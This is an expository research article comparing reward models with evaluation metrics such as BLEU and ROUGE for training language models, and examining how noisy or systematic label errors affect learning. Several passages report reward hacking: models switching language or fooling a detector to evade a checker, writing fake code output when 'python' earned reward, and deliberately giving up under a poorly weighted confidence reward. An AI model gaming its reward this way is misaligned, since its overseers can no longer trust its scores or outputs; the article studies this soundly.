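Reward models and evaluation metrics both take a text and return a score. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that researchers in the two fields pay too little attention to each other's work, and finds that fewer than 10% of their citations go to the other field. Two small experiments suggest what these researchers may be missing.

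In the first, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. For each pair of similarly rated translations, the task was to pick the one that people had rated higher. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
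| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi, the small metric, was competitive for translations out of English but clearly worse for translations into English. This suggests that a small scorer built for one task can match a much larger general model. It isn't evidence for BLEU, because CometKiwi learned from data and doesn't count shared words as BLEU does.

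The second experiment used yes-or-no judgements of whether an article supported its summary. The answers of several large language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with people's answers at 0.42 to 0.50. An older model fine-tuned on such judgements reached 0.59. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, whereas human raters agreed on 73%. The two models probably share some mistakes, which combining their labels would not remove.

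Learned scorers have systematic errors too. Gehrmann cites studies in which reward models favoured long or confident-sounding answers, or gave more weight to style than content. Replacing overlap metrics with scorers that compare meaning did make models less likely to collect the right words without forming fluent sentences.

Gehrmann also notes that common reward-model benchmarks test whether a model picks the best answer and ignore calibration. Many reward models learn only from comparisons, using

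probability that people prefer A to B = σ(s_A − s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the scores and σ is the same function as in KTO's loss. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of −5 and −6. A cutoff of 0 would label both answers good in the first case and both bad in the second. Such a model can be excellent at ranking answers to one prompt and still be useless for labelling them good or bad across prompts.

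### A model's confidence in its own answers

Some developers train a model without references or human labels by rewarding it for being confident. Unlike with a separate classifier, training changes the confidence itself. One version samples several answers, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a yes-or-no reward for matching it. Other versions use a continuous reward, such as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

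He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that these rewards amplify what the model already prefers. Let *p* be the probability of the most common answer and β the strength of the penalty for drifting. If a round of majority-vote training ran until it reached its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 40% grows to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves more slowly, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't contain the correct answer, so the probability of "Charlotte Brontë" would grow just as fast as that of "Jane Austen" if the model gave it more often.

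The rewards can be accurate even when the majority is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers but 92% of the rewards were correct at the start. Most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer, so they correctly received no reward.

This may help explain why self-confidence rewards often work at first. He et al. trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on majority-vote answers initially matched or beat training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

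The form of the reward affects how the model fails. In the same study, a reward that multiplied the token probabilities led to overly brief answers, because every extra token lowers the product. A reward that averaged over tokens removed the advantage of short answers but led to repetition, because the model could raise its score by repeating predictable text.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found both problems in a model that writes programs (*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*). They tested four continuous confidence rewards, all averaged over tokens. After 100 steps, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and repetition had increased. With rewards from real program tests, responses still had about 5,300 tokens. One confidence reward briefly reached 16.6% accuracy, compared with 15.4% for the real tests at step 100, but all four later levelled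 off or declined. Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs, which made it less useful for telling them apart.

Switching to real tests works better if training on the confidence reward stops early. After 50 steps of one confidence reward, 40 more steps with real tests brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as using real tests from the beginning. After 105 steps, the same 40 steps with real tests brought it to only 12.0%. Another reward did less lasting damage, and accuracy still recovered to 14.8%.

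Using a model's own confidence as the reward is safer with a small set of problems. He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 training problems, but models collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of a mathematics test, without their answers, improved results on that test and on another. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong also improved results on other problems. The researchers think so few examples change the model only locally. The starting model also affects reward accuracy, which stayed above 80% for a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions but fell to nearly zero by step 200 for a base model.

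It is also possible to reward accurate confidence instead of high confidence, but this requires correctness labels. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) asks the model to state a confidence *q* and combines a yes-or-no correctness label *c*, which is 1 or 0, with a penalty called the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 0.6 and 0.33 when it states 0.9, so it gets a higher reward on average by stating its true chance of being right. In the experiments, this reward greatly improved calibration while accuracy stayed high, whereas yes-or-no rewards alone often make calibration worse.

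If correctness has too little weight in the reward, a model can score higher by giving up. Suppose that weight is *w* instead of 1. A model with a probability *p* of being right then gets an average reward of p × (w − 1 + p) if it tries and states its confidence honestly, and 0 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence. When *w* is 0.5, giving up gets a higher reward on every question where the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this pattern in practice, with badly designed confidence rewards lowering accuracy mainly on harder questions.

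The correctness label still has to be accurate. If it comes from exact match, the model learns to output the probability that its answer matches the reference word for word. For a full sentence about Jane Austen, that probability is close to zero even when the model assigns the fact a high probability.

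## How people judge models trained on BLEU and ROUGE

Researchers mostly measure the effect of a reward with another automatic score, and a model can raise that score without giving people better answers. For BLEU and ROUGE, a few teams also asked people to rate the trained models' output. In the older studies, on translation and summarisation, the metric rose more than people's ratings, which sometimes fell sharply. Two 2025 studies of general-purpose assistants reached opposite conclusions about whether overlap with a reference makes a good reward. All the training runs below used the metric as a continuous score, with no cutoff between good and bad.

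### Translation and summarisation, 2016 to 2020

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes translation networks trained first on reference translations and then with reinforcement learning. The reward was a variant of BLEU for single sentences, which takes the lower of precision and recall. For English-to-French translation, the second stage raised the BLEU score of eight combined networks from 40.35 to 41.16, but people's average rating of 500 examples, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations scored 4.82, so there was still some room for improvement.

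The researchers noted that the sample was small and that people may not notice a gain of 0.8 BLEU. They also suspected a mismatch between BLEU and what people value. They did not use reinforcement learning in their tests on Google's own production data.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher found a much larger gap in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017). They trained networks to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each of 100 articles, five people scored the summaries from 1 to 10.

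| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the ROUGE-L reward alone produced the highest ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. Many ended in fragments. One summary, about a racing driver, ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but scored 50.0 on single-word overlap, while the tidier summary from reference training scored 41.6. Combining the reward with some ordinary training on the references fixed this, and people then rated the summaries slightly higher than those from reference training alone. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model may offer similar protection.

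*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested ROUGE by using it to select summaries rather than to train a model. A model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, and a program kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of candidates grew, people's preference for the chosen summary peaked earlier and at a much lower level than it did when a reward model chose. But when the researchers trained a model hard to maximize an early reward model's scores, those scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

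The same researchers found that ROUGE predicted people's preferences less well as the summaries improved. It matched their preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from an ordinary fine-tuned model, but in only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback.

Poor references may partly explain these results. The researchers also had people rate the CNN and Daily Mail references, from the same collection that Paulus and colleagues used. On a seven-point scale, the references scored 5.54, while the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, or 5.68 after adjusting for length. The references were highlights from the news sites, and some left out a key point or added facts not in the article. A network that imitated them perfectly would have scored lower than one that copied the opening of each article.

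### BLEU and people's choices between two answers

By 2025, developers had better models to start from, and other models could write good references, so Chang and colleagues tried BLEU again. Before training anything, they used about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, excluding ties, to check how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer users had voted for.

| Rule for picking the better answer | Agreement with users |
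|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

Chang and colleagues give two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% in the section on the experiment. BLEU with five references was therefore 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. At this sample size, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU was close to the reward models by either figure.

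Extra references help because a word sequence counts toward BLEU if it occurs in any of them, so an answer can match one reference in its first sentence and another in its second. But using five references instead of one good one raised the result by only about two points. Agreement was lower for models whose references differed more in length from the answers (a correlation of −0.78). Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's.

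BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same answer can be written in ways that share no words, such as "1/2" and "0.5". It did best on writing and code. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave higher agreement than either alone, so the two presumably make some different mistakes.

The 74.2% agreement on chatbot pairs is far above the 57% for ROUGE in 2020, but the tasks differ. Each 2020 comparison used summaries from the same model, while the chatbot pairs usually came from two different models and often differed considerably in quality. GRPO compares several answers from one model, which is closer to the harder 2020 task, so the 74.2% may overstate how well BLEU ranks answers during training.

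### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO, using BLEU against a single reference as the reward. From their pool, they chose the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. For comparison, they trained the same models with the smaller reward model, with random rewards, and by ordinary fine-tuning on the references. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the answers on four benchmarks of open-ended requests. The table gives the average scores.

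| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training the larger Qwen model with BLEU as the reward produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain from using the reward model. BLEU produced about three-fifths of the gain on the smaller Qwen model and did slightly better than the reward model on Llama. Random rewards did not produce these gains, so the models were learning something from BLEU.

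BLEU training did not seem to make the models less creative, even though BLEU compared each answer with one reference when many answers could be good. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 after BLEU training and 67.2 after training with the reward model.

The BLEU-trained model's answers also contained a larger share of supported claims. A program extracted factual claims from the answers and checked them against web search results. On questions about current facts, the results supported 63.9% of the claims after BLEU training, 56.0% after reward-model training and 57.2% after fine-tuning. BLEU also led by smaller margins on two sets of questions that need long answers. The check covers only the claims an answer contains, so a series of true statements could score well without answering the question.

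The case for BLEU is weakest against longer fine-tuning, since a developer who has references can train on them directly. With as many steps as the BLEU run, fine-tuning did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Chang and colleagues argue that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. In their main runs, however, fine-tuning made the larger Qwen model's answers more repetitive than BLEU training did, and longer, at an average of 947 tokens against 686.

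Other researchers later found a much larger gap between BLEU and a reward model. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) tested the released BLEU-trained models on four benchmarks of chat and creative writing. The Llama model averaged 11.6, while one trained with a reward model averaged 24.0. The gap for Qwen was at least ten points (the average printed for the reward-model version is lower than its individual scores imply). The reward-model versions also planned their answers before writing them and trained on different prompts, so the reward was not the only difference.

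### Two annotators and 120 prompts

Chang and colleagues also had two of the paper's co-authors compare the larger Qwen model's answers after BLEU training with its answers after reward-model training. They sampled 120 prompts, 30 from each benchmark. Neither annotator had set up the comparison or seen any of the answers before. The researchers hid which model had written each answer and removed openings such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!", which could have revealed the model.

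One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of cases, and the second annotator did so in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that people found the two models comparable.

These percentages count every tie in BLEU's favour. The remaining judgements are wins for the reward model, 39 from the first annotator and 57 from the second, which makes 96 in total. Both annotators had a clear preference on only 63 prompts, so together they recorded at least 57 ties. That leaves at most 87 wins for BLEU, and fewer if they both recorded a tie on any prompt. The models may well have been close, but the annotators preferred the reward model more often.

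On the 63 prompts where both annotators had a preference, their agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34. If each annotator chose the two models about equally often, they agreed on roughly two-thirds of these prompts. People in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed on 66.9% of comparisons between news summaries, so this much disagreement is normal for the task. But it makes 120 prompts too few to detect a small difference between the models.

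The annotators did not compare the BLEU-trained model with the starting model or the fine-tuned one. Their judgments therefore show only that training on BLEU and training on a reward model gave similar results. The evidence that BLEU training improved the model at all comes from the judge model's grades.

### PrefBERT

A month later, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* that training on ROUGE-L could ruin a model. They proposed replacing overlap metrics with PrefBERT, a small model (150 million parameters) that compares an answer with a reference and predicts a quality rating. They trained it on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5.

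The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 chat models with GRPO, using ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT or a 3-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. They also fine-tuned both chat models on the reference answers. GPT-4 then compared answers to 3,346 test prompts with the references and scored them from 1 to 5, with a 4 or 5 counting as a success. Four of the paper's authors scored a smaller sample without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated only the 3B models and, for comparison, a much larger Qwen model. The table shows success rates in percent.

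| Training | 1.5B model, GPT-4's scores | 3B model, GPT-4's scores | 3B model, people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.87 | 53.22 | 37.80 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.79 | 40.74 | 41.66 |
| BERTScore | 6.50 | 47.89 | 41.46 |
| PrefBERT | 65.37 | 70.70 | 51.0 |
| Reward model | 65.73 | 71.55 | 31.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 14.64 | 14.14 | 13.41 |

The drop from 38.87% to 8.79% is the most striking result, but nobody checked it with human ratings. For the 3B model, which has both human and GPT-4 ratings, GPT-4 rated the ROUGE-L-trained version well below the starting model, while people rated it slightly above. Both people and GPT-4 rated PrefBERT training above ROUGE-L training.

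GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed most about the model trained with the reward model. GPT-4 gave it the highest success rate of the 3B models, while the annotators rated it below the starting model and found its answers far too wordy. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 for the starting model and 258 after PrefBERT training. Excess length can't explain GPT-4's low scores for the model trained with ROUGE-L, because its answers averaged 182 words, almost the same as the starting model's.

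The human ratings are also less reliable than they appear in the table. Li and colleagues describe a sample of 150 prompts, but several of the percentages can't come from 150 ratings per model and exactly match 82. With 82 ratings, ROUGE-L's lead over the starting model would be about three answers. PrefBERT's overall success rate of 51.0% is also lower than its rate on each of the three sets of prompts (55% to 60%), so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The ratings are good evidence that ROUGE-L training did not severely damage the 3B model, but they are too weak to show that it helped.

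Li and colleagues describe the model's answers after ROUGE-L training as generic and sometimes repetitive. The share of repeated word pairs rose from 4.7% before training to 8.6% after. When a prompt asked the trained model to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, it only defined each one. The much larger Qwen model did the same, so the reward may not have caused that failure.

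### Metric and references

The choice between BLEU and ROUGE-L probably isn't the main reason for the conflict, because both teams also tested BERTScore, and it worked in one set-up but failed in the other. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on 1,000 prompts, using BERTScore with five references, and got an average of 44.2, the same as with BLEU and five references. In Li and colleagues' experiment, BERTScore damaged the 1.5B model even more than ROUGE-L did.

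The exact metric may still matter a little. A reward that combined BLEU and ROUGE-L scored 41.6 in Chang and colleagues' test. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, and METEOR, another overlap metric, as rewards for answering questions about speech. Training on a metric gave the best results on that metric, usually at the expense of the others. BLEU had the best average, though that average covers only automatic metrics.

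References matter more. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen model on the same 1,000 prompts with references from different sources. The starting model scored 34.3, and training it with the reward model on 1,000 prompts raised the score to 44.1.

| Source of the references | Average score after BLEU training |
|---|---|
| Original collection, by people and models | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
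| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

A stronger model does not necessarily write better references for this purpose. Gemini was among the strongest models on the list, but its references gave almost no improvement, while those from a small Llama model worked nearly as well as Claude's. Length is a likely reason, since Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and the model in training could write at most 512. Even an answer at that limit would lose about a quarter of its score to BLEU's brevity penalty, so the reward would favour answers that keep going until the limit cuts them off.

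BLEU agreed with people more often when it used five references instead of one, but training did not clearly improve. Training with all five new sources together worked better than training with any one of them, but slightly worse than training with the original collection alone. Across the five new sources, the correlation between agreement with people's choices and the trained model's score was only 0.34, and five data points are too few to establish even that.

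Li and colleagues' references were often poor. They came from Reddit answers, web documents and an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Fine-tuning on them, which uses no overlap metric, cut the 1.5B model's success rate on the Reddit questions from 49.2% to 2.6%, while ROUGE-L training cut it to 5.7%. Any method that made the model write more like those references would probably have lowered its score.

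On the prompts with references from text-davinci-003, the rate fell from 47.4% to 37.9% with fine-tuning and to 17.9% with ROUGE-L as the reward, so here the reward did more harm than imitating the references. However, each model was trained on all three sources at once, so patterns learned from the Reddit answers may have spread to the other prompts.

### Starting models and prompts

Chang and colleagues started from models with little or no training as assistants, while Li and colleagues started from finished chat models, so the same references could have opposite effects. When Chang and colleagues asked for four headlines about bio-energy, the untrained Qwen model produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean in it. Almost any sensible reference is better than that. A finished chat model may already write better answers than the references, and in that case training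 it to match them more closely makes it worse.

The scores fit this explanation. BLEU training closed about 60% of the gap between the 7B model's starting score and the score of its developer's chat version. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, the same comparison gives about 70%. The BLEU-trained model did not beat the chat version on average in either set of results, and Chang and colleagues did not try BLEU training on the chat version itself.

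Model size may also matter. Training on ROUGE-L hurt the 1.5B model much more than the 3B model, and BLEU helped the 7B Qwen model more than the 3B one. But size alone can't explain why the two studies conflict, because they also conflict at 3B, the only size both tested. There, GPT-4.1-mini gave higher grades after BLEU training, while GPT-4 gave lower scores after ROUGE-L training.

Prompt selection had a large effect on BLEU training. With 1,000 prompts each time, the 7B model reached these averages:

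| Prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lowest starting BLEU | 45.3 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Medium starting BLEU | 38.8 |
| Highest starting BLEU | 33.4 |

Chang and colleagues write that BLEU improved the model in every case, but one of their results, 33.4, is slightly below the starting score of 34.3. A model whose answers already resemble the references has little left to learn from more overlap. Li and colleagues did not select difficult prompts, which probably made their results worse. That can't explain a collapse, since Chang and colleagues' model still gained more than six points when trained on random prompts.

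The amount of training is another possible cause. Li and colleagues' models generated about 118,000 answers in training, roughly three times as many as those in Chang and colleagues' main runs. The 2020 selection experiment suggests that optimizing further for an overlap score can lower quality after an initial gain. This explanation is a guess, because neither team measured human ratings at different points in training.

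### Judges

Some of the conflict comes from the judge models. On the benchmark WildBench, whose scores run from −100 to 100, the BLEU-trained Qwen model scored about 31 in Chang and colleagues' results, while the released version scored −6.5 in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. Scores evidently depend a good deal on the judge and the prompt format, so only comparisons within one paper mean much.

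People's ratings conflict much less than the automatic scores do. Raters in Chang and colleagues' study found BLEU training roughly as good as training with a reward model. Those in Li and colleagues' study preferred ROUGE-L training to training with a reward model, although the model trained with that reward model had learned to ramble. Raters in neither study found that an overlap reward had ruined a model with 3 billion parameters or more. But they did prefer PrefBERT to the overlap rewards. PrefBERT also uses a reference, and it is small enough to take little compute to run.

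The most plausible explanation is that an overlap reward makes a model's answers more like the references, which helps if the references are better than the model's own answers. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle whether this is right. Testing it would require training the same chat model on strong and weak references, with both BLEU and ROUGE-L, and asking people to compare each result with the starting model.

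### Scores within one prompt

Neither study provides evidence for a fixed cutoff between good and bad answers, because GRPO only compares the scores of answers to the same prompt. The older experiments also compared scores. Google's researchers subtracted the average score of 15 sampled translations from each translation's score, and Paulus and colleagues subtracted the score of the network's most likely summary.

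In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a prompt about world population, the preferred answer scored 0.18 and the other 0.10. In another, a prompt about fraudulent financial advice, the preferred answer scored 0.087 and the other 0.027. Any cutoff low enough to accept both preferred answers also accepts the worse answer about population.

A cutoff would probably have done the most harm on prompts with very low starting scores, where BLEU training worked best. A cutoff of 0.3 would have labelled most or all of the answers in a typical group bad, leaving GRPO little or nothing to learn from.

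## What wrong labels do to learning, and which repairs work

The harm from wrong labels depends largely on whether the errors are random. If they are, a model can learn from surprisingly poor labels, and a short calculation shows how poor they can be. Overlap metrics make non-random errors, which depend on an answer's length and wording. The calculation is still worth doing for these metrics, but its prediction can be badly wrong.

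### Random errors

Let R and A again be the rates of wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers. Errors are random if every acceptable answer has the same chance R of a bad label and every unacceptable answer the same chance A of a good one. Count a good label as 1 and a bad label as 0. The average label is then 1 − R for acceptable answers and A for unacceptable ones, and the difference is

J = 1 − R − A

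Now suppose a share α of the answers to a prompt is acceptable, so the average label in the group is A + αJ. GRPO subtracts that average, which leaves

acceptable answers: (1 − R) − (A + αJ) = J × (1 − α)

unacceptable answers: A − (A + αJ) = −J × α

With perfect labels, these would be 1 − α and −α. Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by J.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for a whole GRPO run. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, the labels give no direction on average. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. They estimate that labels with a J of 0.5 need about twice as many training steps as perfect labels. (The formula beside that estimate is upside down.)

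In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, ROUGE-L at its best cutoff wrongly rejected 9% and wrongly accepted 52% of Llama-3-8B's answers. That gives J = 1 − 0.09 − 0.52 = 0.39, so if the errors were random, training would take about 2.6 times as long.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the labels, σ, so the gap between the average advantages of acceptable and unacceptable answers becomes J / σ. In a large group, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = A + αJ is the share of answers labelled good. About 55% of the Llama answers were acceptable, which makes the gap 0.88, or 44% of the 2.01 that perfect labels would give. If only 10% of the answers were acceptable and the error rates stayed the same, the gap would be 23% of its value with perfect labels. The loss is greater on hard questions because most of the answers labelled good would be unacceptable.

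Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Unit tests labeled each program pass or fail, and the researchers flipped some labels at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
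| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. The researchers also argue that random errors affect the speed of learning but not where it ends. The experiment can't confirm this, because the runs with wrong labels were still behind when they stopped. The researchers had also switched off GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty on, their analysis predicts that training settles at a point that depends on J, so more training steps alone would not close the gap.

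Wrong acceptances did more damage than wrong rejections at the same J. The formula for the gap may explain this. Early in training, when about 13% of programs are correct, J / σ is about 1.6 with wrong rejections only and 0.7 with wrong acceptances only. Groups of eight narrow this difference but don't reverse it. With wrong rejections only, good labels are rare but always right, while with wrong acceptances only, about five in six good labels go to wrong programs. The paper instead cites its formulas for the end of training, but those predict the opposite result.

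### The same J with different results

The Austen answers show how J can mislead when errors are systematic. Exact match accepts one of the two correct answers and rejects both wrong ones, so J is 0.5. A token-F1 cutoff of 0.4 accepts both correct answers and one wrong one, "Jane Eyre", so J is also 0.5. A model that learns to satisfy exact match always answers "Jane Austen". A model trained with the cutoff could answer "Jane Eyre" every time and get a perfect reward.

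At a cutoff of 0.5, J is zero, so a model would learn nothing from these labels if their errors were random. But the labels consistently favour the two short answers over the full sentence and "Charlotte Brontë", and a model can easily learn that preference.

J can also change during training. Random error rates stay fixed, whereas systematic ones shift as the model learns which answers pass.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

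In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and corrupted the yes-or-no labels in different ways. They trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of new sums that the models got right on a single attempt.

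| Error in the labels | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: half of correct answers rejected | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Random: half of wrong answers accepted | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Correct answers rejected if they contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted if within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted if they contain "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
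| Wrong answers accepted if they contain "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well behind when half its correct answers were rejected. Systematic rejections did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified.

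Consistently accepting the same kinds of wrong answers was much worse. When near misses counted as correct, almost every answer was labeled good by about step 50, so the models had little left to learn from. When "python" in an answer triggered a good label, the models began to write text that looked like code and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

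C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage is the one GRPO would calculate from correct labels. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger *t* tend to be better than the rest. In 51 runs, each with a different three-word trigger, common triggers with a negative C tended to make training collapse, while those with a positive C made it level off early. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and had a C of −0.13. Rewarding it led the model to repeat the prompt, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar C (−0.14) but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy.

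The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models would do. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because the labels biased them toward overestimating or underestimating. Consistency also mattered, since the models did not learn to exploit "python" when it earned a good label only half the time. An overlap metric always gives the same answer the same label.

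The researchers also tried accepting any answer whose length fell in a certain range. This usually just delayed learning, because the range was hard for the models to hit. The harm was greater when the range was wide or close to the length the models would have used anyway.

### Noise in programming rewards

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models on short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was a continuous score based on the share of tests passed, with a penalty for answers in the wrong format. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.487 on 90 validation problems.

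The paper's main experiment reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen share of groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached with correct results, though the 95% interval allows for a loss of almost three points. With 30% reversed, the score was about two points below 0.890, and at 40% it fell substantially. The paper says its results do not establish a general limit.

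Reversing every label in a group of answers is an unusually mild error. It flips the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability *p*, the average advantage shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p but the answers keep their relative positions. Errors in individual labels scramble the order. At a noise rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.864 when they reversed individual labels, compared with 0.900 without errors. Overlap metrics mislabel individual answers, and they repeat the mistake whenever the same answer comes up. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time and say their experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

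Their runs with judge models, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests, are closer to real labelling. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing tests, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. With only one run per judge, it's unclear which of the smaller judge's faults caused the decline.

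### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mainly slow learning. If a model can learn to trigger wrong acceptances, training levels off or collapses. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit either lower accuracy gradually or do limited damage.

This resolves much of the apparent conflict. In one cited experiment, flipping the labels for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes lowered scores by up to 9.8 points, because such answers repeatedly reward the model for mistakes it already tends to make. Some results still don't fit. For example, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped labels, although J was 0.4.

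Persistent label errors don't always harm learning. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with yes-or-no labels from either the original three or so tests per problem or about a hundred stricter ones. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But after 400 steps, the main model trained on them scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems than it did when trained on the stricter tests, and the data make a loss of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The wrong programs were varied, and the models already wrote them before training, so there was apparently no common trick to learn.

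### What carries over to word overlap

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. None of the experiments above trained on word-overlap labels.

J applies to yes-or-no labels in any subject. Continuous scores have no error rates, so the equivalent is the average score of acceptable answers minus the average score of unacceptable ones. For the F1 scores of the Austen answers, this difference is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. It has the same weakness as J, because it can be positive even when "Jane Eyre" scores higher than the full sentence.

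How much harm the systematic errors do probably depends on whether one trick works across many questions. "Jane Eyre" passes only on questions about Jane Austen, and the model can't see the reference, so such errors may do as little damage as Zhang's weak tests. Partial answers are more worrying because a model that knows the month and year of an event can guess the day and still pass an F1 cutoff of 0.5 on question after question, much like the near misses in arithmetic. Listing several names also works across many questions if the metric gives such lists a passing score.

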